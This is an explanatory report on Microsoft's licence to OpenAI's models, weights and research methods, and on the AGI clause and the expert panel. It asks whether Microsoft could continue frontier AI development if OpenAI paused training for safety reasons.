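# Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and its own superintelligence effort: could it carry on if OpenAI paused?

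## How Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI, and what continuing its work would mean

Microsoft has been the main commercial partner of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since 2019. It invested about $13 billion in three rounds, built supercomputers that OpenAI used to train its models, and put those models into its own products. It holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Since October 2025 it has also been free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. AGI is, roughly, a system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI (MAI), led by Mustafa Suleyman, trains models under the MAI name.

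A laboratory pauses when it deliberately stops training new models, releasing them, using them inside the company, or all three. Suppose OpenAI stopped training because it judged its next model too dangerous to build. If Microsoft could continue the work, the frontier (the most capable models and the effort to produce better ones) might keep advancing at nearly the same rate, and the pause would mostly change which company leads. If Microsoft could not, the pause would remove one of the strongest developers from the work for as long as it lasted. Any competitor might gain from OpenAI's absence, but Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models, while the others would start from their own.

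### Making a frontier model, and licensing one

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a program feeds the model text and other data in short pieces, or tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability was high and grows as the probability falls. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

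Developers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, developers count only the active parameters.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some also use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

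A finished model is a set of files. Anyone with the weights, the inference code (the software that runs the model) and enough suitable chips can operate it without the developer's help. But the weights do not show how the model was made. The training data, the order and settings of the training runs, and the lessons of failed experiments are kept in the developer's records and its staff's memories.

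A licence is an owner's permission to use something on stated terms. Under an exclusive licence, the owner may not give comparable rights to others. Microsoft's licence was exclusive until 27 April 2026. It is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to other companies, as PPC Land explains. A company with the right to use a model may hold the model's files itself or have access only through the owner's servers. In at least one documented case, Microsoft had both the right and the files. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's leading language model.

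### From a cloud contract to dependence

GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, traces Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI to 2016. At the time, OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, its own cloud service, partly for the publicity. Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million compute donation over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure.

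In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for much more computing power to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought it would cost too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning only as a source of chips.

Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. He wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" on looking into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in model training. Gates wanted Microsoft to build the capability in-house. Nadella later testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest, because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the other approaches of the time. So Microsoft's dependence began as a choice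 against the course that MAI now follows, and one of its reasons was a weakness in exactly the skill that a successor to OpenAI's models would call for. (The emails are exhibits that Musk's side filed to support his lawsuit, as GeekWire points out, and they make up a partial record. The 2019 judgement is also seven years old and says little about Microsoft's skill today.)

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. It also said that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This did not give Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

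The contract behind the announcement stayed private for almost seven years. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reported that the 36-page document became public in 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. The court dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 after the jury found that he had filed too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A dismissal for late filing does not settle what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology.

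The 2019 contract is good evidence of where the two companies started but a bad guide to their present rights, because they have rewritten the terms since. OpenAI (2025) described the October 2025 deal as "a new definitive agreement", and the amendment of 27 April 2026 now governs the licence (OpenAI, 2026). An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as a change of structure, a merger or a dissolution. Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the money and so had an effective veto. But GeekWire's examples don't include a halt to training, and the veto belonged to a corporate structure that OpenAI replaced in October 2025, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft could forbid a pause today.

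Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, though neither company disclosed this until January 2023, when Microsoft committed a further $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) said it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products and that Azure would power all of OpenAI's workloads. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, already used OpenAI's models, and Microsoft soon gave the Copilot name to assistants across its other software.

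Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had received OpenAI "know-how" as well as models, and had won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported. By that account, Microsoft would in future be entitled to place one employee for every ten of OpenAI's. The version in Luciano-Adams (2026), *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, differs slightly: 20 engineers over the first three years, with a resulting share of one engineer in ten. If Microsoft used this right fully, some of its people have seen OpenAI's methods up close. But a right to place staff is weak evidence of what those staff learned, and neither report gives the number Microsoft sent.

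In an April 2022 email, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* IBM had built the personal computer in the 1980s and left the operating system to a small supplier, Microsoft, which then took most of the value. Nadella testified that the investment in OpenAI was risky because Microsoft was outsourcing its AI capabilities to a start-up and, in addition to the $13 billion, using scarce computing power to develop OpenAI's technology.

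Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has paid off so far. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership, Quartz reported. Quartz put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth an estimated $135 billion.

It is less clear how far the dependence has loosened. OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers, including Amazon, and under the April 2026 terms it may serve its products on any cloud, though Azure remains its primary one. The change in Microsoft's licence doesn't show whether its own models could replace OpenAI's, which would have to be measured. The Next Web argues that giving up exclusivity makes sense only if Microsoft no longer needs it because it has models of its own, but Microsoft may simply have traded exclusivity for money and certainty. The same amendment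 ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI and fixed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030, subject to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes.

### Three senses of carrying on

People who say that Microsoft could "continue" OpenAI's work may have quite different things in mind.

The least demanding way to continue OpenAI's work is to keep its best model in service. Microsoft would go on running the model for its customers after OpenAI stopped training new ones, or even after OpenAI stopped serving it. It would need the weights or other dependable access to the model, the inference code, chips, and engineers who can keep a large service running. Customers might notice little change. But Microsoft would not be advancing the frontier, and the model would lose ground each month to those of other laboratories.

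Microsoft might also improve the model by running further post-training on the existing weights, connecting the model to better tools, or letting it use more computation on each answer. Microsoft would need permission to modify the model as well as run it, and the code, tasks and graders used in post-training. According to the October 2025 post, Microsoft keeps rights to items including the architecture, weights, inference code and finetuning code. These improvements can be large, but they start from a base model whose pretraining is over.

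Training a successor, meaning a new model more capable than the best one OpenAI had when it paused, is much harder. That earlier model may well be better than the best one OpenAI had released. Developers usually train a successor with a new pretraining run that uses more computation or better methods, followed by post-training to match. Rights to the old weights help only indirectly, for instance through distillation or by using the old model to help with research. The items named in the October 2025 post do not include pretraining data or pretraining code. A team with only the old model would have to work out for itself a good part of what OpenAI already knows.

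There is no sharp line between an improved model and a successor, since enough post-training can turn an old base model into something that deserves a new name. But the claim that a pause would change who leads without slowing progress requires successors, probably more than one. Keeping an existing model in service doesn't support that claim, and improving one supports it only until the gains run out.

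### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that Microsoft could carry on rarely appears in full. Set out as an argument, it looks like this:

- **Premise 1:** Microsoft may use what OpenAI has made.
- **Premise 2:** Microsoft may build further on it.
- **Premise 3:** What Microsoft would hold after a pause is a sufficient start.
- **Premise 4:** Microsoft's own laboratory can take the next step.
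- **Premise 5:** Microsoft has the people and the computing power.
- **Premise 6:** Microsoft would choose to carry on.
- **Conclusion:** If OpenAI paused, Microsoft would continue its frontier work, and the pause would change who leads more than how fast AI advances.

The first two premises concern contracts, and readers can largely check them against what the companies have published. Premise 3 concerns whether Microsoft can actually get the model files, because a right to a model is of little use on the day of a pause if Microsoft cannot reach them. Premises 4 and 5 overlap but are distinct, because a company may own plenty of chips and employ good researchers without having shown that it can train a frontier model. Premise 6 concerns motive, and Microsoft's position is awkward because it owns over a quarter of OpenAI, whose pause it would be undoing.

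This kind of argument depends on all six premises being true, so it can be implausible even if each premise is plausible. For illustration, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Microsoft could also get around the first three if MAI were strong enough to train a successor from scratch, since it would then need neither OpenAI's weights nor permission to build on them. In that case Microsoft would be one of several competitors, and its licence would be no special reason to expect a pause at OpenAI to fail.

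The premises also leave out timing. If Microsoft needed two years to produce a model that OpenAI would have finished in six months, OpenAI's pause would still have slowed that line of work by a year and a half, even though Microsoft eventually carried on. The conclusion holds only if Microsoft can take the next step soon.

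## What Microsoft may use: models, products and research methods

Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until the end of 2032, so Premise 1 is true of most of what a customer would recognise as OpenAI's technology. It is less clear whether Microsoft may still use OpenAI's research methods. The companies gave that right an earlier end date in October 2025 and didn't mention the right when they amended the deal in April 2026. Even where Microsoft has a right to a model, it may not have a copy, and the companies have published very little about how Microsoft gets copies.

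Most of what outsiders know about the licence comes from two blog posts. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly summarised the October terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI announced the amendment on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft's blog carries the same wording, so neither company can easily disown it. Both posts are probably accurate as far as they go, because Microsoft's shareholders rely on such statements and a false one could lead to lawsuits. But the posts are short, and the April one covers the licence in two sentences, whereas the 2019 contract ran to 36 pages. Neither the October agreement nor the April amendment appears to be public, so outsiders can't check their definitions, exceptions or grounds for termination.

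### The terms side by side

In the table, IP is intellectual property, meaning legal rights over inventions, software and business secrets. An API is the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model.

| Term | October 2025 | After April 2026 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Rights through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Licence through 2032 | Who decides which guardrails are appropriate, and whether that condition still applies |
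| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive | Whether any other company has comparable rights |
| Research IP | Rights until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned | Whether the rights survive, and until when |
| Architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code | Outside research IP; Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned separately | Whether these rights also end in 2032 |
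| IP for data-centre hardware and software | Outside research IP; Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned | How much training software this covers |
| OpenAI's consumer hardware | Excluded | Not mentioned | Whether the exclusion still applies (probably) |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, alone or with others; a compute threshold applies if it uses OpenAI's IP before AGI | Not mentioned | Whether the threshold still applies |
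| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, with Azure first | When OpenAI may skip Azure |
| Delivery of files and documentation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | What Microsoft receives, in what form and how soon |

### Rights to models and products

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products are the strongest part of its position. They last for more than six more years and cover future models as well as current ones. If OpenAI stopped training new models at the end of 2027, Microsoft could offer the last licensed model to customers for another five years.

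The phrase "through 2032" most naturally means that Microsoft would have to stop using OpenAI's models when that year ended, but it could also describe a licence that lets the customer keep whatever it received during the term, as some software licences do. The difference matters most for anything Microsoft builds out of OpenAI's weights. If its right to the weights ends in 2032, its right to a model it made by retraining them might end too. Microsoft would then have less and less reason to spend money on such a model as the date approached.

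The companies said that Microsoft gets models OpenAI makes after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they did not say who judges what is appropriate. If OpenAI does, it could pause its own work on safety grounds and insist on guardrails strict enough to keep Microsoft from using the same model. If Microsoft judges for itself, the condition restrains it very little. The contract might instead set a standard that a court could apply. The companies announced no similar condition for models made before AGI, even one that OpenAI had come to think dangerous, so a pause before AGI would not obviously restrict what Microsoft does with models it already has.

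A right to "use" a model could also mean several things, from running it to training new models with its help. The October terms suggest that Microsoft may use OpenAI's IP to build models of its own. They set a compute threshold for when Microsoft "uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI", which would be pointless if Microsoft could not use the IP for this at all. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US markets regulator, describes rights to OpenAI's IP, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". Read narrowly, this would let Microsoft put OpenAI's models into Copilot but not use them to build its own. The October wording is older but should count for more, because an overview sentence in an annual report is a poor guide to the limits of a contract.

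On its earnings call of 29 April 2026, two days after the amendment, Microsoft told investors it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products' test results and reduce the cost of running them. Its two examples were multi-step retrieval in Copilot and Researcher, a Copilot agent that now adapts its reasoning to the complexity of what the user wants, with much shorter delays and better accuracy. Microsoft could have made both improvements by changing the software around a model, without changing the weights. So the examples show that Microsoft does more than resell OpenAI's models, but are weak evidence that it retrains them.

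### Rights to research methods

The October terms define research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Examples might include a way of filtering training data or the settings that keep a large training run from failing partway through.

Lawyers call this kind of knowledge a trade secret. A company with permission to use a trade secret still needs somebody to tell it the secret, whereas it could read a patent, which is published, and start work. Microsoft's research rights are therefore useful only for what OpenAI has disclosed, and a list of rights doesn't show how much that is.

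Under the October terms, Microsoft's research rights were also due to end sooner than its rights to models. Even if no panel ever verified AGI, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's models in 2031 and 2032, but not the confidential methods behind them.

Microsoft could still train models after those rights ended. US trade-secret law generally allows a company to discover a method independently, so MAI's researchers could keep using what they had worked out themselves or read in published papers. They could not use what Microsoft had learned from OpenAI in confidence. An engineer who had worked with both companies' methods for years would find it hard to separate the two. Some contracts address this with a "residuals" clause, which lets employees use what they remember without notes. Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft has one. They also don't know whether Microsoft would have to remove OpenAI's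 methods from its existing training systems when the rights ended, or would only lose access to new methods.

### Where the ingredients of a frontier model fall

Making a frontier model takes many things, and the companies assigned only some of them to one class or the other. Readers have to infer where the rest belong from the definition and the list of exclusions.

| Ingredient | Class under the October 2025 terms | Basis |
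|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of a released model | Outside research IP | Stated |
| Inference code and fine-tuning code | Outside research IP | Stated |
| Data-centre hardware and software | Outside research IP | Stated |
| Models meant only for internal deployment or research | Research IP | Stated |
| Training settings and lessons of failed experiments | Research IP | Inferred: they are confidential methods |
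| Pretraining code | Probably research IP | Inferred: it is missing from the exclusions |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Probably research IP | Inferred: they might count as fine-tuning code instead |
| Training data | Unclear | Inferred: data is not a method |
| A finished model that OpenAI meant to release but has not | Probably outside research IP | Inferred from the word "intended" |
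| The base model behind a released assistant | Unclear | Inferred: it has weights, but OpenAI may keep it for internal use |

Pretraining code matters most for building a successor. The companies excluded "finetuning code" from research IP rather than all training code, so pretraining code probably remains research IP, which has the shorter term. But they also excluded "any IP related to data center hardware and software". A large training run needs software that divides the work among thousands of chips, moves data between them and recovers when a chip fails. Some of this might count as data-centre software, in which case Microsoft would keep rights to a fair part of the software needed for pretraining.

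Reinforcement-learning environments are the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. One might contain a software project with a bug, tools for editing the code, and tests that score the fix. OpenAI could argue that the environments are part of how it develops models and are therefore research IP. Microsoft could reply that reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning, so the environments belong with the fine-tuning code. Engineers sometimes use "fine-tuning" to include reinforcement learning and sometimes to exclude it. Whether Microsoft may use the environments would affect how much it could improve an existing model, because good ones take a lot of time and money to build.

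Training data fits neither class well. A collection of text is not a method, although the procedure for cleaning and mixing it is. OpenAI also cannot license data it does not own. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) discloses, for example, that News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. Such an agreement may forbid OpenAI to pass the material on. Microsoft might then need its own deals with publishers even if OpenAI shared everything it was allowed to.

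The October terms treat internal models oddly. Research IP excludes weights but includes models meant only for internal deployment or research, and a model largely consists of its weights. The most sensible reading is that internal models are an exception to the exclusion of weights, because the companies first included them in research IP and then wrote that "beyond that" it leaves out weights, architecture and other items. Without this exception, Microsoft's right to an internal model would end by 2030 while its right to that model's weights continued, which makes little sense.

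The class of a model depends on what OpenAI meant to do with it, so OpenAI's most capable model could fall in the class with the shorter term. Developers sometimes train a large model, use it to teach smaller ones by distillation, and sell only the smaller ones. If OpenAI never intended to release the large model, Microsoft's right to it would be a research right. A similar doubt applies to base models. Customers normally see the assistant and not the base model it came from, but engineers who wanted to redo the post-training would often rather start from the base model. Whether "model weights" includes the base model depends on the contract's definitions.

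### What Microsoft lost with exclusivity

Until April 2026, exclusivity kept OpenAI from giving other companies rights like Microsoft's. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*, OpenAI could now give comparable rights to companies such as other cloud providers and technology partners.

Going by the announcement, Microsoft could put the same models into the same products after the amendment as before it, and until the same year. A copy of the weights at Amazon would not make Microsoft's copy any worse. But Microsoft lost its protection against other companies selling the same models, so they may earn it less money.

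Even this was a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI already had deals with Microsoft's main competitors, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. In the summer of 2025 it arranged to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division became the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Foley describes the April terms as Microsoft's formal approval of what was already happening.

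Exclusivity was also going to end anyway. The October post gave AGI as the end point. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that its exclusive IP rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030". On that account Microsoft would have had a non-exclusive licence for 2031 and 2032 in any case, and the April amendment brought the change forward by at most four years and eight months. (2030 is also the end date for research IP, so Microsoft may have been squeezing two different terms into one sentence.)

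Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could also give another company, such as Amazon, the right to hold and modify its weights. Both companies could then carry on if OpenAI paused. But OpenAI would have to agree to this, and a company that had stopped for safety reasons would probably refuse. The Amazon deal that Foley describes covers distributing a product, which falls well short of a right to retrain the model inside it. Microsoft, by contrast, got OpenAI's consent years ago, and OpenAI cannot simply decide to withhold it now.

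Microsoft may have trouble sharing that advantage. Under US law, the holder of a non-exclusive licence to patents or copyrights generally can't transfer it without the owner's permission. The October terms allow Microsoft to pursue AGI "in partnership with third parties", but the companies did not say whether a partner may see OpenAI's weights or code. If not, Microsoft could not bring in a stronger laboratory to work on them and make up for a weakness in its own.

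### Did the research rights survive April 2026?

In its April post, OpenAI refers to a licence to "OpenAI IP for models and products" but does not mention research IP. There are several possible reasons for this.

The simplest reading is that the research rights did not change and still last until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030. The companies amended the October agreement and did not announce a replacement, and an amendment normally leaves in place any terms it does not address. The April post also omits Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI, yet Microsoft is still pursuing it.

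The companies may instead have kept the 2030 date for research IP and dropped AGI as a trigger. They did this with OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley takes those words to mean that the "until AGI" condition is gone, but they describe only the payments. Almost the only reason to think the same change applies to research IP is that both had the same trigger in October.

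It is also possible that Microsoft gave up the research rights. The companies said the amendment was meant to "simplify" the partnership, and they described the surviving licence in the words they had used in October for the class of IP that excludes research. Microsoft's annual report, published after the amendment, fits this reading because it mentions "models and infrastructure", both of which fell largely outside research IP, but not methods. Microsoft made other concessions in April, including exclusivity, and it no longer has to pay OpenAI a revenue share. Research rights could have been part of that trade.

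"OpenAI IP for models and products" could also be read much more generously, as now covering all the IP that goes into models and products, including methods, through 2032. But the companies had separated methods from models and products with some care only six months earlier, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to tell its shareholders if it had gained two more years of access to OpenAI's methods.

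The research rights probably survived. The post is only a summary, so its failure to mention them is weak evidence that such valuable rights ended. The annual report adds little either way, because the word "including" introduces examples, not a full list. But their survival is uncertain, and it affects how well Microsoft could carry on. If the rights survived, then during a pause in 2027 or 2028 Microsoft could lawfully use whatever OpenAI had taught it about pretraining, unless a panel had verified AGI by then and the old trigger still applied. If they ended in April, Microsoft could still run and fine-tune OpenAI's released models, but it would have to use its own methods to pretrain a successor.

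### A right to a model and a copy of it

Microsoft can do nothing with its licence until it has the files, or at least dependable access to a machine that runs them.

Microsoft has had OpenAI's model files before. Altman's October 2020 message about a copy of GPT-3 is direct evidence of this for one model, and Nadella's testimony that Microsoft received "know-how" suggests that OpenAI shared more than weights. Neither shows what Microsoft receives today, when the models are far more valuable and the two companies compete for the same customers.

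Nadella testified in May 2026 that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026). Microsoft was a defendant and had an interest in denying control, but his account fits the published terms, which give Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's technology and no power to direct its staff. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, Microsoft could not order an OpenAI engineer to copy a model onto Microsoft's servers or explain how it was trained.

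OpenAI uses many of Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft could have OpenAI's newest weights on its own disks and still have no permission to use them. When OpenAI trains a model on rented Azure machines, the files are a customer's data, and cloud contracts normally bar the provider from opening a customer's files for its own purposes. To build an OpenAI model into Copilot, Microsoft's systems must at least be able to send requests to the model and get answers back. To retrain the model, Microsoft's engineers would need a copy that they could read and change.

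Timing is just as uncertain. The April post's only rule on timing is that Azure gets OpenAI's products first, unless Microsoft cannot provide what a product needs and decides not to. The rule applies when OpenAI releases a product, so it gives Microsoft nothing while a model is still in training or internal testing. If the contract obliges OpenAI to deliver weights as soon as training ends, Microsoft might already have a model that OpenAI then decided not to release. If OpenAI delivers only at release, a pause could leave Microsoft with a model months behind OpenAI's best.

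Microsoft would also need enough explanation to use the files. Its rights include the architecture and inference code, and the weights are unusable without them. Even with them, a team that takes over software written for another company's systems can spend weeks getting it to run properly, and longer getting it to run cheaply. Research methods are harder still to hand over, because researchers often pass them on only by working alongside someone.

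If OpenAI refused to deliver something it owed, Microsoft could sue. A court might order OpenAI to perform the contract or might award money, which would not give Microsoft a model. Either outcome could take months, a delay that would weaken the claim that Microsoft could carry on at nearly the same rate. Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes guard against this with an escrow, where a neutral third party holds a copy of the code and releases it to the customer if the supplier stops supporting it. The companies mention no escrow in either post.

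OpenAI could stop training new models and still meet all its obligations to Microsoft. Having a right to a model but no copy of it would harm Microsoft most if OpenAI paused because it thought that model was dangerous, since OpenAI would then have a reason to withhold it.

Nadella testified, according to Waters, that he was afraid when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023 that Altman or some of his staff would go to Google or another competitor, or found one of their own. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, but this evidently did not reassure him. The testimony is only suggestive, because he may have feared a stronger competitor more than a gap in Microsoft's own knowledge. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the licence alone would have let Microsoft continue.

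### When the contract might become public

The terms are most likely to become public through OpenAI's plan to list its shares. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration document for a share sale in the United States, as Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports. The regulator can review a confidential S-1 before investors or the public see it. Once the S-1 is public, it will normally have to describe the contracts the business depends on, and companies usually attach such contracts as exhibits. They may black out some passages, so a schedule for delivering weights could stay hidden.

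OpenAI warned prospective investors in its record funding round that its business could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates" the commercial partnership, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. The warning appeared in an earlier document seen by CNBC. An OpenAI spokesperson called it a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years. The warning implies that Microsoft can end the partnership in some circumstances. It leaves open whether OpenAI could ever end Microsoft's licence before 2032, which is what would matter if the two companies fell out over a pause.

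The wait will probably last into 2027. In September 2026 Altman postponed the listing to 2027, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* gives the first half of 2027, relaying the Financial Times. US rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so the terms could stay private until a few weeks before the sale.

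## The AGI clause and the limit on Microsoft's own training

Premise 2 is that Microsoft may build further on OpenAI's work, which requires broader permission than using it. A company could have the right to run OpenAI's models in its products but have promised not to develop competing ones, and Microsoft was in roughly that position for years. Since 28 October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI, and nothing the companies have disclosed limits the size of a model it builds without OpenAI's IP. If it uses OpenAI's IP, a limit on training computation may apply. The companies have never published the figure, and since April 2026 it has been unclear whether the limit still exists.

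### What Microsoft could not build before October 2025

The best evidence about the old restriction comes from Suleyman, who worked under it. When he joined Microsoft in March 2024, the OpenAI deal barred the company from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he told them. Suleyman had some reason to emphasize the limit, because it helped explain why Microsoft had no leading model, but other accounts agree with his. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) says it was "contractually prevented" from doing so. OpenAI and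 Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it could not before.

The bar would have lasted until 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported this before the October deal, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, and Business Insider later gave the same date, according to the news aggregator Briefly. Both publications relied on unnamed sources, but the date is plausible because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was also due to run through 2030.

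Nobody has published the size of the cap. Goldman and Kahn report that the companies expressed it in FLOPS, which the Fortune article defines as calculations per second. That unit measures a computer's speed, whereas a limit on model size would more naturally be set in total training operations. Fortune may have confused the two.

Microsoft could still train some models under these limits, including smaller language models and algorithms for image and voice, according to Axios. It was also short of computing power. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. Because both the contract and the computing shortage held Microsoft back, its modest record before October 2025 is weak evidence about how good its researchers were.

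### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2025

A separate term, the AGI clause, let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The Decoder reported that the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*.

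The definition was loose enough that the board could have defended either declaring AGI early or putting it off for decades. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks, or the work that earns most of the world's wages. It might or might not include physical work such as nursing and construction. It was also unclear whether a system would qualify if it outperformed people but cost far more than they do.

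When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI would meet it once its board determined that its systems could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would then end. The Decoder puts Microsoft's maximum at $92 billion at the time. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a total of about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of earning this money, so the board would have been forecasting profits, using a method Microsoft had to approve.

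Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, on the strength of one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). Nolan also writes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which fits the 2019 clause but not the 2023 test, where Microsoft had a say over the method. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that AGI was within sight, while Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year. If OpenAI's board had sided with Altman, Microsoft could have lost the most valuable part of the partnership even though Nadella didn't believe OpenAI had reached AGI.

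OpenAI's fears are less well documented but not hard to infer. Microsoft could have refused to approve any method likely to end its rights. The Decoder reported that Microsoft also wanted to remove the clause altogether, and withheld its consent to OpenAI's corporate restructuring while the two sides argued. By then Microsoft was competing with OpenAI for business customers. OpenAI refused to give up the clause, which was its only known means of keeping its most powerful systems from a competitor that had already paid for access. The negotiators discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have delayed the point at which the clause took effect.

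The old clause could have helped OpenAI make a pause effective. If its board had judged a new model too dangerous to develop further, and the model plausibly met the definition of AGI, the board could have declared it AGI and kept it from Microsoft as well.

### The expert panel

OpenAI largely gave up that option in October 2025. Under the new terms, if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration before some of Microsoft's rights changed. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft because OpenAI can no longer decide by itself. But Microsoft's continued access matters more for a pause, because it doesn't depend on what the panel decides.

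The companies did not say who would choose the panel, how long it could take, which definition of AGI it would apply, or whether Microsoft could challenge its decision. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said jointly that the announcements did not change the October terms. They also said, in a passage Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. So the contract still had a definition, but it could have been the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test or something newer. Experts might apply the 2019 wording by testing a model on a wide range of jobs, whereas the profit test would need people who can forecast a company's earnings.

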